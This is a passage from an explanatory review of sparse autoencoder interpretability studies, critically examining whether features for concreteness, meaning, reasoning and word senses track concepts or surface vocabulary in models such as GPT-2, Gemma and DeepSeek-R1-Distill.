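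A feature for politics and a feature for abstractness would score the same on the study's terms, and changing the frame cannot distinguish them because every frame contains the same terms.

### Stable features and accidents of the word list

CharlesL also looked for individual features biased toward one category, meaning that their mean activation there was twice as high as in the other, with a minimum of 50. A feature counted as robust if it was biased in at least four of the five frames. Of the robust features, 57 were biased toward concrete words (33 in all five frames) and only 18 toward abstract words (four in all five). CharlesL suggests that physical objects have fairly fixed properties, while the meaning of an abstract idea depends more on the words around it.

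CharlesL then looked up the robust features on Neuronpedia, a website that gives labels and example texts for SAE features. About 70 percent of the concrete ones had labels for physical or perceptual subjects, including biological classification, blood, astronomy, woodwork and mineralogy. The remaining 30 percent looked like accidents of the word list. One was labeled "the letter m", probably because several of the concrete words contain that letter. The abstract features were similarly mixed, with one for problems and issues but also one for AI and technology and one for gender and culture. Removing the apparent accidents would leave about 40 concrete and 12 or 13 abstract features. This estimate relies on short labels, which may be wrong.

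Even the features with sensible labels may not track concreteness. The criterion uses a mean over ten words, so a strong response to a single word can satisfy it. A feature that fires at 500 on "blood" and at zero on the other 19 words has a mean of 50 on the concrete words and zero on the abstract words. If it does this in every frame, it counts as fully robust, although it tracks only blood. The larger number of robust concrete features could then mean that more of the concrete words have a strong feature of their own, which might change with a different list of ten words.

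A more favorable explanation for these narrow features is feature splitting, in which a general feature such as "math" breaks up into finer ones such as "algebra" and "geometry" as the SAE gets larger (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*). A general feature for physical things could have split into features for blood, minerals and stars. But these features would also exist if the model had never represented concreteness as such. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could train smaller SAEs on the same layer and look for a feature that fires on all ten concrete words and on new ones.

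The bare words give another reason for caution. Their overlap of 0.154 is close to that of the framed prompts, but bias on bare words and bias on full prompts had a correlation of only 0.211 across features, so one explains less than 5 percent of the variance in the other. The correlation was 0.384 for words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "limestone", and 0.080 for single-token words. CharlesL attributes the difference to ambiguity, since the single-token words include "bridge" and "trunk", which have several meanings.

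Where the features are read may also matter. In a prompt like "Limestone is", CharlesL read them at "is", where the model predicts how the sentence continues. With a bare word, they are read at the word itself, with no earlier text. Different features could fire at these two positions even if the model represented the word in the same way. So the weak correlation means that a feature chosen on full prompts may be a poor detector on single words, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model separates the categories.

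### What the Wikipedia sentences add

For the Wikipedia sentences, CharlesL reports that all 57 concrete and all 18 abstract robust features were active, and calls this the strongest result of the tests. It is actually one of the weakest, because "active" meant only an activation above zero. If one firing anywhere in the 280 sentences was enough, a feature that fires on 1 percent of them would have had a 94 percent chance of passing:

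$$1 - 0.99^{280} \approx 0.94$$

The sentences also contained the same target words, so a feature for blood will be active in those that contain "blood". CharlesL notes that the test didn't check whether the features still fired more often on the same category. A feature that had fired only on concrete prompts could fire equally often on both kinds of Wikipedia sentence and still count as persistent. The result shows that these features aren't confined to the templates, but not that they remain selective in ordinary text.

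The overlap figure of 0.325 is also hard to interpret. The post compares it with 0.5 without justifying that threshold. CharlesL had earlier treated a lower overlap, 0.28 to 0.29, as a sign of weak separation, so by that standard the separation in real text was weak too.

But that comparison may be unfair to the claim, because overlap probably grows with the number of sentences. The estimate of 0.325 lies above its own interval of 0.264 to 0.315. CharlesL calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which repeatedly samples from the original sentences with repeats allowed. Each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct sentences, and CharlesL says this loss of variety lowers the overlap. If so, a set of 20 prompts should also have a lower overlap than a set of 280 sentences, even if the model separates the categories equally well in both.

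Suppose a feature is unrelated to either category and fires on 5 percent of all texts. With ten prompts per category, it has a 40 percent chance of firing at least once on the abstract side and the same chance on the concrete side, so it has a 16 percent chance of being shared. With 140 sentences per category, it is almost certain to be shared. Many such features would raise the overlap without any change in how the model treats abstract and concrete words. The reading position also changes from the last token to the target word, which makes the comparison even harder.

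A fairer comparison would draw ten Wikipedia sentences per category at random, measure the features at the target word in both the prompts and the sentences, and repeat the draw many times. One could also use the same data to count how many of the 75 robust features still had a higher mean in their original category. Neither check would need new text, but testing whether the features track anything beyond the original 20 target words would require new ones.

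### The same content in different forms

The second series changes the wording of the content itself. *A black box made less opaque part 1* starts with designed texts in seven categories: Python code, web addresses, math, non-English text, social media posts, formal English and conversational English. There were ten texts in each category. The author ran them through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and took the five most active features for each category as candidates. The "specialist" was the candidate with the highest score:

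$$\text{specialist score} = n_{in} - n_{out}$$

Here $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the numbers of texts inside and outside the category on which the feature reaches an activation of at least 5. The Neuronpedia labels fitted the category for nearly all the most active features. But the author also looked at individual tokens and found that the math specialist fired mainly on operators such as "+" and "=", and the Python specialist on closing brackets followed by a colon and on keywords such as "for" and "if".

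*A black box made less opaque part 2* tested whether the specialists from part 1 tracked form or meaning, using 241 matched sets of texts written with the help of a language model. Most sets expressed the same content in three forms. One set, for example, contained "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The specialists were mostly inactive on the new texts, with modest activity mainly on those containing distinctive symbols, such as emojis and mathematical notation. The author concluded that the original wording had confounded the specialists.

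This conclusion is more convincing for some categories than for others. In part 1, the math, Python and social media specialists scored between 5 and 10 out of 10, so their failure to activate on reworded texts is informative. The specialists for formal and conversational English scored only 1 or 2, so they had hardly distinguished their categories even then. The new texts also reused several sentences from part 1 unchanged, including "I need to finish this project by Friday."

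The author then chose new specialists for each form and compared the top five of each list. Forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.13, or roughly one shared feature out of five. When scoring a feature for one form, the author left the other forms of the same topic out of the contrast texts, so a feature for math in general could have topped all three math lists without penalty. Instead, one feature ranked first for symbolic arithmetic, and another ranked first for both forms written in words, despite their different wording. The second feature could simply detect number words, though, which "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" have in common.

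An overlap of 0.13 is far below 1.0, the value the author expects from perfect meaning detectors. But 1.0 is a demanding standard, because even two samples of texts in the same form might produce different top-five lists, especially when the scores are whole numbers and ties are likely. Comparing two halves of the texts in one form would show how much of the difference is noise. Still, two random lists of five from 24,576 features would almost never share any, so the specialists do carry over to some extent.

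By contrast, when the whole set of feature values was compared, cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.50 for different forms of the same topic and 0.14 for different topics. The author suggests that the most specialized features detect surface form, while the overall pattern of activity represents meaning.

The author later repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model about 70 times larger. The specialist lists again overlapped little, averaging 0.181, compared with 0.151 in the new analysis of GPT-2 Small. The cosine similarities were 0.825 within topics and 0.695 across them, a much smaller gap than in GPT-2 Small. Clustering by topic appeared only in the last of the four layers tested. When the comparison used the 20 most active features instead of the most specialized ones, different forms of a topic shared 60 percent of them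 in Gemma and 19 percent in GPT-2. Many of those shared features may be general ones that fire on most texts, since 7 to 38 percent of Gemma's features were active on any given text.

The evidence that the overall pattern represents meaning is weaker than the evidence about the specialists, because texts on the same topic often share words. For example, "I think the meeting went pretty well today" and the nearly identical "She thinks the meeting went pretty well today" count as two forms of one topic. Two of the three social media versions differ mainly in their emojis. High similarity between such texts could come from the shared words alone, the same lexical confound that affects single features. Comparing only pairs with no words in common, such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three", would remove this confound.

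## Reasoning features tested with inserted words and counterexamples

Language models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and these traces are full of words such as "wait," "maybe" and "alternatively." A feature that fires on the traces but not on ordinary text could therefore track the reasoning or only these words. One research group identified 46 such SAE features as reasoning features, while another examined several hundred candidates and accepted none.

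### Forty-six features chosen by vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) first compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and ranked words by how much more often they occurred in the traces. After removing words that are common in books, they picked ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They hypothesized that such words mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally.

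They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and scored every feature over 10 million tokens:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{near}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{near}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{far}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{far}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{near}$ is the feature's mean activation in a window from two tokens before to three tokens after any of the ten words, and $\mu_i^{far}$ is its mean everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each mean into a share of the total. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for an equal spread. The first term becomes zero for a feature that is active around only one word, and is multiplied by 0.43 for a feature that is equally active around two. The score therefore screens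 out a feature that detects only "wait", but a feature for hesitant wording in general can still score high.

The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46. They required each feature to fire reliably on a relevant idea across varied reasoning tasks and to affect output words connected with reasoning. They had already used the score to select features that are active around hesitant and reflective words, so it is unsurprising that many of them fire in hesitant and reflective passages.

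Steering provides more independent evidence. As the model wrote, Galichin and colleagues added a feature's direction to its activations, at twice the feature's maximum activation. They took the majority answer from four attempts at each question in three sets: 30 competition problems (AIME 2024), 500 other math problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the accuracy for three of the seven features they report, with the average output length in thousands of tokens in parentheses.

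| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |

The paper reports a 13.4-point gain on AIME together with traces that are 18.5 percent longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 61104 produced the gain, which is only four problems out of 30, and slightly shortened the traces. Feature 4395 produced the longest traces and raised the score by one problem.

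All seven features improved the AIME score, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the researchers had picked the most promising features after trying all 46 on MATH-500. There, nine features raised the score by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

Even a real gain from amplifying a feature would be consistent with the feature tracking vocabulary rather than reasoning. Amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then check its work because it has learned to do so after that word. This is plausible because, in an earlier experiment, replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially raised its accuracy on competition problems.

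Galichin and colleagues also report that their features exist in the model trained to reason but not in its base model. This too fits both readings, since a model trained on reasoning traces learns their style as well as their content.

### Three criteria and a list of candidates

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma and colleagues, sets out to test this kind of claim. It cites several other studies that compare chain-of-thought text with direct answers and treat the features with the largest differences as reasoning features. The paper counts a feature as genuine only if it meets three criteria:

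- It activates reliably on reasoning in varied domains and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider."
- It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the tone, vocabulary or presentation but keeps the logical content.

The definition of reasoning itself is broad, and includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

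To find candidate features, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each of three sources. The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which contains traces for difficult math problems, and General Inquiry, which contains reasoning about science, puzzles, everyday decisions and other subjects. The contrast texts came from the Pile, the collection of general text mentioned earlier. The researchers cut every text to 64 tokens and took each feature's maximum activation. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical spread, and kept the top 100.

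The main experiments cover three layers of Gemma-3-12B, three layers of Gemma-3-4B, and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The DeepSeek layer and its SAE are the same ones that Galichin and colleagues studied. Testing these seven layers on two reasoning corpora gives 14 configurations. Another eight configurations cover three more models and two alternative rankings, bringing the total to 22.

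Most of the candidates were only moderately selective to begin with. Their average Cohen's d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main configurations. The paper reports AUROC for one configuration, where the top 100 features averaged 0.667, so a reasoning text scored higher than an ordinary text about two times in three. (The paper's formula counts ties as zero, which would lower the figure for features that are often inactive.) A feature that met the first criterion should score much higher.

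The lists also depended heavily on the corpus. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the top-100 lists for s1K-1.1 and General Inquiry shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so some features carry over from math to general questions, but most do not.

Comparing reasoning traces with ordinary web text was likely to select features that detect style, because the two also differ in topic, grammatical person and tone. If the traces were cut to 64 tokens by keeping their openings, much of the sample will consist of restated questions and plans rather than the reasoning that follows. A better contrast set would contain first-person text in the same style but without reasoning, and using it might change which features rank highest.

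### Inserting the words that activate a feature

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning corpus, along with the strongest two-token and three-token sequences. They inserted these into ordinary text and measured how much the feature's activation rose. If a feature's top words were "Wait," "So" and "Let," an altered text might begin "Wait So Let The museum opens at nine." The added words contain no reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning should respond little.

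They tried eight ways of inserting the words. Some placed three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, substituted them for random words or added them as a list with commas. Others inserted two pairs or one triple, in some cases with the words that usually come before them. For each method, the researchers compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and again computed Cohen's d. The largest of the eight effects determined the feature's class. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals:

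| Class | Largest effect (Cohen's d) | Candidates out of 1,400 | Range per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 23 to 66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6 to 16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14 to 25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10 to 55 |

The paper's main figure, that 45 to 90 percent of candidates are token-driven to some degree, combines the first three classes, and the weak class contributes a good deal to it. With normally distributed scores, a Cohen's d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, so altered and unaltered texts would be hard to tell apart. A feature that tracked reasoning but also responded slightly to the word "therefore" could fall into this class.

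The result is also much weaker in the two older Gemma 2 models from Google that the researchers tested. Only 1 to 8 percent of the candidates there are strongly token-driven, depending on the model and corpus, and 44 to 57 percent are context-dependent. Inserted words therefore strongly activate many of the candidates in Gemma 3 and the two Llama-based models, but not in every model.

Taking the best of eight methods creates few chance false alarms. With 500 texts in each group, an effect of 0.2 is about 3.2 standard errors from zero, and eight attempts would produce one that large by chance less than 1 percent of the time. However, the best result shows only that some arrangement of the words, possibly one that never occurs in normal writing, can raise the activation. It does not show that the feature mostly responds to those words in real traces.

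For many features, though, the effect was large. In eight of the 14 configurations, inserting words had a larger average effect than the average difference between real reasoning and ordinary text. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 27, for example, the top 100 features for s1K-1.1 had an average d of 0.888 between the two corpora, while inserting a few words produced an average d of 1.471.

Cohen's d measures a rise relative to the spread of scores, so a large value need not mean that a feature fires as strongly as it does on reasoning. The paper gives actual activations for only one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with s1K-1.1:

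| Texts | Mean activation | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that inserting words brings activation to the same level as real reasoning. The insertions close 94 percent of the gap in mean activation, which supports this conclusion, but only 36 percent of the gap in median activation. The difference suggests that a minority of features with very high activations dominates the means.

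The effects are harder to interpret because the experiments compare the altered text with unaltered text, not with text that has the same number of unrelated words inserted. In the configuration just described, placing words at the start was the most effective method for 69.7 percent of features. Some of that effect could come from the disruption of putting any three stray words at the start of a passage.

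Another measure in the paper gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Ma and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's total activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens. In all seven combinations of model and layer, this share was higher on average for the General Inquiry candidates than for the s1K-1.1 candidates. If insertion measured reliance on particular words, the General Inquiry candidates should have responded more, but they responded less in six of the seven combinations. A less worrying explanation is that their strongest tokens are common ones such as "I," which ordinary text already contains, so adding more has little effect. In that case, the test misses features that detect common words.

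A context-dependent result is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks a concept, because features for common words or for phrases longer than three tokens can also produce it. Two of the features that Ma and colleagues examined further responded to the phrase "First, I need to," which is longer than any sequence they had inserted.

### Searching for counterexamples

The third criterion requires a different test, which Ma and colleagues applied only to context-dependent features. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, a feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts that activated the feature, with the activation at every token. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might detect and then wrote five texts that showed the pattern without reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating texts that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern.

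The researchers ran the new texts through the model under study. If $M$ is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, a counterexample had to meet one of these conditions:

$$\text{false positive: } a(x) > 0.5\,M \qquad\qquad \text{false negative: } a(x) < 0.05\,M$$

For a feature with a maximum activation of 600, a text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the activation above 300, and a paraphrase with reasoning counted if the activation stayed below 30. The search ended once it had found at least three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature.

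In configurations with more than 20 context-dependent features, the researchers randomly sampled 20. Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as genuine and labeled 236 as confounds with high confidence. The result was the same for another 126 features in the additional experiments.

The stopping rule looks very easy to satisfy. Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind in ten rounds, and the feature had to fail on only three of each. A feature that responded wrongly to just 10 percent of these deliberately difficult texts would still have a 79 percent chance of producing three failures of each kind.

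Most features failed much faster than this. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 47 met the stopping rule in the first round, 68 met it in the second, and three ran to the limit of ten. Meeting the rule in the first round required at least three of the five texts of each kind to succeed. So for most features, the result does not depend on a few chance successes in a long search.

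Ma and colleagues list all 20 features from one configuration, Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 with General Inquiry. In 11 of the 20, Gemini's interpretation refers to the first person or to the phrase "I need to." Feature 4010 is the clearest case. It reached about the same activation, roughly 677, on a text about wiping crumbs off a table and on the opening of a reasoning trace, both of which began with "First, I need to." It did not fire on a paraphrase that divided nine cookies among three friends and gave the answer. In these examples, the phrase alone determined whether the feature fired, and the arithmetic had no visible effect.

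Other features responded to words for breaking up a task, connectives such as "then" and "next," or nouns such as "process" and "topic." In other configurations, common confounds included openers such as "Let's break down" and formal phrases such as "The problem asks."

Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. In one supposed false positive, a person assembling a bookshelf decides to look for the pre-drilled holes to determine which board goes at the bottom. Another is about checking which car tire is low. Both involve working out what to do, and the paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, so a feature that fires on them may be detecting reasoning.

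Some false negatives have a similar problem. In one original text, the writer considers the state of AI research and thinks about which areas have progressed most. The paraphrase says that generative AI is advancing rapidly and that recent models produce high-quality images and text. It keeps the conclusion but leaves out the deliberation, so it might be correct for a reasoning feature not to activate.

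Human raters could settle such cases by checking whether each text contains reasoning, but the paper describes no independent rating. Gemini proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. An independent check matters more for the many examples in which someone plans a practical task than for texts about wiping a table.

### Steering the top features in Gemma

Ma and colleagues also carried out a small steering experiment with the three highest-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. They used the same steering strength as Galichin and colleagues, twice a feature's maximum activation:

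| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering with two of the three features lowered scores considerably, though the paper describes these results as minimal changes or degradations. GPQA questions have four answer options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of 13.6 percent suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. An intervention this strong could disrupt a model's writing regardless of what the feature represents.

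The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the gains in the DeepSeek model, which came from other features chosen partly for their effect on accuracy. Ma and colleagues treat steering as supplementary because a change in accuracy doesn't necessarily show whether a feature represents reasoning.

### Why a sparse dictionary might prefer cue words

The paper also offers a mathematical reason why contrastive ranking might find cue words instead of reasoning. Theorem 3.1 considers an activation that combines a fixed cue with a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

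$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents the cue, such as the word "wait," and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning. It is spread evenly and at random over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ sets its overall size. The dictionary already contains all $k$ directions, which are at right angles to one another. The only question is how much of each part survives when the code $z$ has to minimize reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

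$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions.

Because the directions are at right angles, the penalty acts on each one separately. It reduces every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. The cue has all its strength in one coefficient, which stays nonzero at $a - \lambda/2$. The rest of the reasoning is divided among many coefficients of typical size $\sigma = b/\sqrt{k-1}$, most of which may fall below $\lambda/2$.

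The theorem expresses this through the ratio of the threshold to the typical coefficient, $u = \lambda/(2\sigma)$. The expected energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) that survives in the reasoning part is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2 \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $b^2$ is the energy that was there originally. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives lower values than the bound:

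| Threshold relative to the typical coefficient ($u$) | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact surviving energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Suppose the cue and the rest of the reasoning have the same energy, with $a = b = 1$, and that $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the cue keeps 64 percent of its energy. If the rest of the reasoning is spread over four directions, it keeps about 50 percent of its energy. If it is spread over 100 directions, it keeps only 1.2 percent, although its total energy before shrinkage is the same in both cases.

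Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number $K$ of features. If reasoning is spread over 1,000 directions and $K$ is 10, the SAE retains at most about 17 percent of the reasoning's energy on average. In both cases, the dictionary contains directions for the reasoning, but the sparse code seldom uses them.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the reasoning part has no stable direction of its own. If models had one direction that was active whenever they reasoned, a sparse code could preserve it as easily as the cue. Reasoning might also consist of common types, such as arithmetic or elimination of cases, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time, which would suit a sparse dictionary well. The theorem shows what happens if reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, but whether it is spread that way is an empirical question.

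The setting simplifies SAEs in other ways. Real dictionaries contain many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The directions are also learned, and training could add one for any pattern that recurs often enough. A real encoder computes its features in one step instead of finding the best possible code. If an SAE penalizes the number of active features instead of their size, the remaining features need not shrink. The researchers call their analysis stylized and say it doesn't fully describe SAE training.

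### What zero out of 248 can show

If the 248 features were an independent random sample and the test never rejected a genuine feature, a count of zero would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 1.2 percent of such features are genuine. But the test may reject genuine features. If it accepted only one in ten of them, the upper bound would rise to about 12 percent.

The paper provides no way to estimate this error. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a positive control, a feature already known to track a concept that goes through the same protocol. Without one, readers can't rule out that the test rejects every feature, which would also produce zero. The third criterion makes this a practical concern, because any feature of a language model may respond somewhat to wording, and a capable adversary has up to 50 attempts to find wording that keeps the feature from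 activating.

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would be a poor control. It would fail token injection even if it tracked the concept, because inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a text makes the text mention the bridge. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would be more suitable, because it fired on different bugs in several programming languages and ignored typos in English. The search would look for correct code that activates the feature and for rewritten code that keeps the bug but doesn't activate it. If the feature passed, the failure of all the reasoning candidates would be much more informative.

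A dense probe, a classifier trained on the full activation vector, could serve as another control. If a probe trained to separate reasoning from other text in the same style passed the counterexample search while every SAE feature failed, that would suggest the model represents reasoning but the features don't isolate it. If the probe also failed, the test might be too strict, or the probe might also have learned style.

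The search for counterexamples also covered only 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main experiments. It left out all 422 features in the partially and weakly token-driven classes, where inserted words had a medium or small effect. The 248 features are 18 percent of all candidates.

The study also doesn't directly test the 46 features from the DeepSeek model. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE, but they selected their candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore and don't report how many features the two lists share. Of their 200 candidates from that SAE, 71 were strongly token-driven, and none of the 40 that went through the search passed. Running the search on features 4395 and 61104 would test the earlier claim more directly.

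Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrastive ranking. They don't rule out features that respond both to cue words and to some aspect of reasoning, and they allow that information about reasoning may be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. They recommend treating a high contrastive score as a hypothesis that needs testing. The evidence for this recommendation is strong even without a positive control, because features such as 4010 ranked among the top 100 for reasoning but responded to a stock phrase in a text about wiping a table.

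## The same word with a different meaning

A feature for river banks and a feature for the word "bank" should both fire on "They followed the river and sat on the bank," but only the word feature should fire on "He went to the bank to cash a check." Sentences with ambiguous words can therefore fill the cell of the two-by-two table where the typical word is present and the concept is absent. Annotators have already marked word senses in thousands of ordinary sentences, so researchers don't need to invent these texts.

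### The most active feature at an ambiguous word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test of this kind, PS-Eval. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences from a collection in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as with an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meanings differ, as with outer space and the space between the teeth.

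After each sentence, the researchers added a phrase such as "The space means" and recorded which SAE feature was most active at the repeated word. By the second "space," the model has processed the whole sentence, including any clues to the word's meaning that came after the first.

If the top feature reflected the word's meaning, it should stay the same when the meaning does and change otherwise. For public SAEs on three models, the top feature was the same in these shares of pairs:

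| Model | Word has the same meaning | Word has different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

In GPT-2 Small, the top feature was much more likely to change when the word's meaning changed, although most pairs still shared a top feature. In the other two models, the meaning hardly mattered.

Those SAEs may still represent the difference. PS-Eval compares only the strongest feature at each word, but several can be active at once, as Templeton and colleagues found at the token "Bridge." Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

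They also looked at which output words some of the top features promote. For "space," the feature from the astronaut sentence promoted "flight" and "gravity," and the one from the sentence about teeth promoted "occupied" and "vacated." The feature for "ball" in the sense of a dance was less convincing. It promoted "oons" and "oon," which turn "ball" into "balloons" and "balloon," so it probably concerns spelling.

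### Features that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined all the features active on a word. They used SemCor, a collection of 37,176 sentences from the 1960s annotated with word senses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They selected two senses for each of 407 nouns and verbs. The two senses had to be far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, and each had to appear in at least five sentences; the average was about ten. They left out common verbs such as "have" and "take" because their senses often differ in grammar more than in meaning.

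For each word, a feature counted as active if it fired on more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one sense. An active feature counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its activations for the two differed by a Cohen's $d$ of less than 0.5. For example, suppose a feature averages 6 on sentences about financial banks, with a typical spread of 4. If it averages 5 on sentences about river banks, its $d$ is 0.25 and it is sense-blind. If it averages 1 on them, its $d$ is 1.25, which is too large for it to count as sense-blind.

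The table shows results for two SAEs on GPT-2, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. The percentages appear to be averages over words, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the two columns before them.

| Layer | Active features per word (32k) | Sense-blind features per word (32k) | Share sense-blind (32k) | Share sense-blind (128k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
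| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The dictionary with four times as many features had a slightly higher share of sense-blind features at four of the five layers, even though a larger dictionary has room for a separate feature for each sense. Minegishi and colleagues found a limited benefit from size in their own SAEs for GPT-2. At layer 4, going from 6,144 to 98,304 features raised accuracy on their test from 60 to 66 percent, where chance is 50 percent, and the last doubling brought no improvement.

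Some sense-blindness is unavoidable because Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the target word in its original sentence, without repeating the word at the end. If one text begins "The bank was muddy" and another "The bank was closed," GPT-2 has processed only "The bank" in both when it reaches "bank," so every feature has the same activation there. Part of the measured share may therefore reflect missing context instead of a fault in the SAE.

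Classifying individual features from so few sentences is also unreliable. With ten sentences per sense and normally distributed activations, a feature with no true difference between the senses would still have a $d$ above 0.5 about a quarter of the time. A feature with a true $d$ of 0.8, usually considered large, would fall below 0.5 about as often. A $d$ above 0.5 also doesn't make a feature a good detector of one sense, so the remaining 68 to 82 percent of active features can't all count as successes.

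### Sense-blind features and word detectors

The paper interprets sense-blind features as detectors of a word's form, but its main example, feature 5132 at layer 8 of the smaller SAE, doesn't fit that interpretation. The feature fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs, and at similar strength on both senses of 232 different words, including "foot," "church," "kick" and "cell." Its Neuronpedia label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale," is clearly wrong, but the feature can't be a detector of the word "church" either, because a feature this dense would appear sense-blind for almost any word.

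At layer 8, the 407 words have an average of 2.7 sense-blind features each, which makes about 1,100 word-feature pairs. Feature 5132 accounts for 232 of these pairs, or about a fifth.

A word detector should fire on a word in all its senses and stay mostly inactive on other words. Ait Hou and Hwa applied both conditions to GPT-2's neurons, ranking them by how consistently and specifically they responded to one word. Of the neurons they identified as word detectors, 67.3 percent were sense-blind and 0.1 percent separated the senses strongly, with a $d$ above 2. Their count of sense-blind SAE features can include features that also fire on other words, so it is an upper limit on how many of the active features are word detectors by their measure.

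The paper's evidence that word form matters in general is stronger. The researchers compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared the target word, its meaning, both or neither. With $M$ as the average cosine similarity of each kind of pair, they computed

$$R_{lex} = \frac{M_{word} - M_{meaning}}{M_{both} - M_{neither}}$$

If word and meaning contribute separately to similarity, the word's share of their combined contribution is $(1 + R_{lex})/2$. In GPT-2, $R_{lex}$ fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87 to 65 percent. Sharing a word increased similarity more than sharing a meaning did in all nine models tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. BERT, which can use the words on both sides of the target, had a lower $R_{lex}$ than GPT-2 at every layer, so missing context may explain some of the effect.

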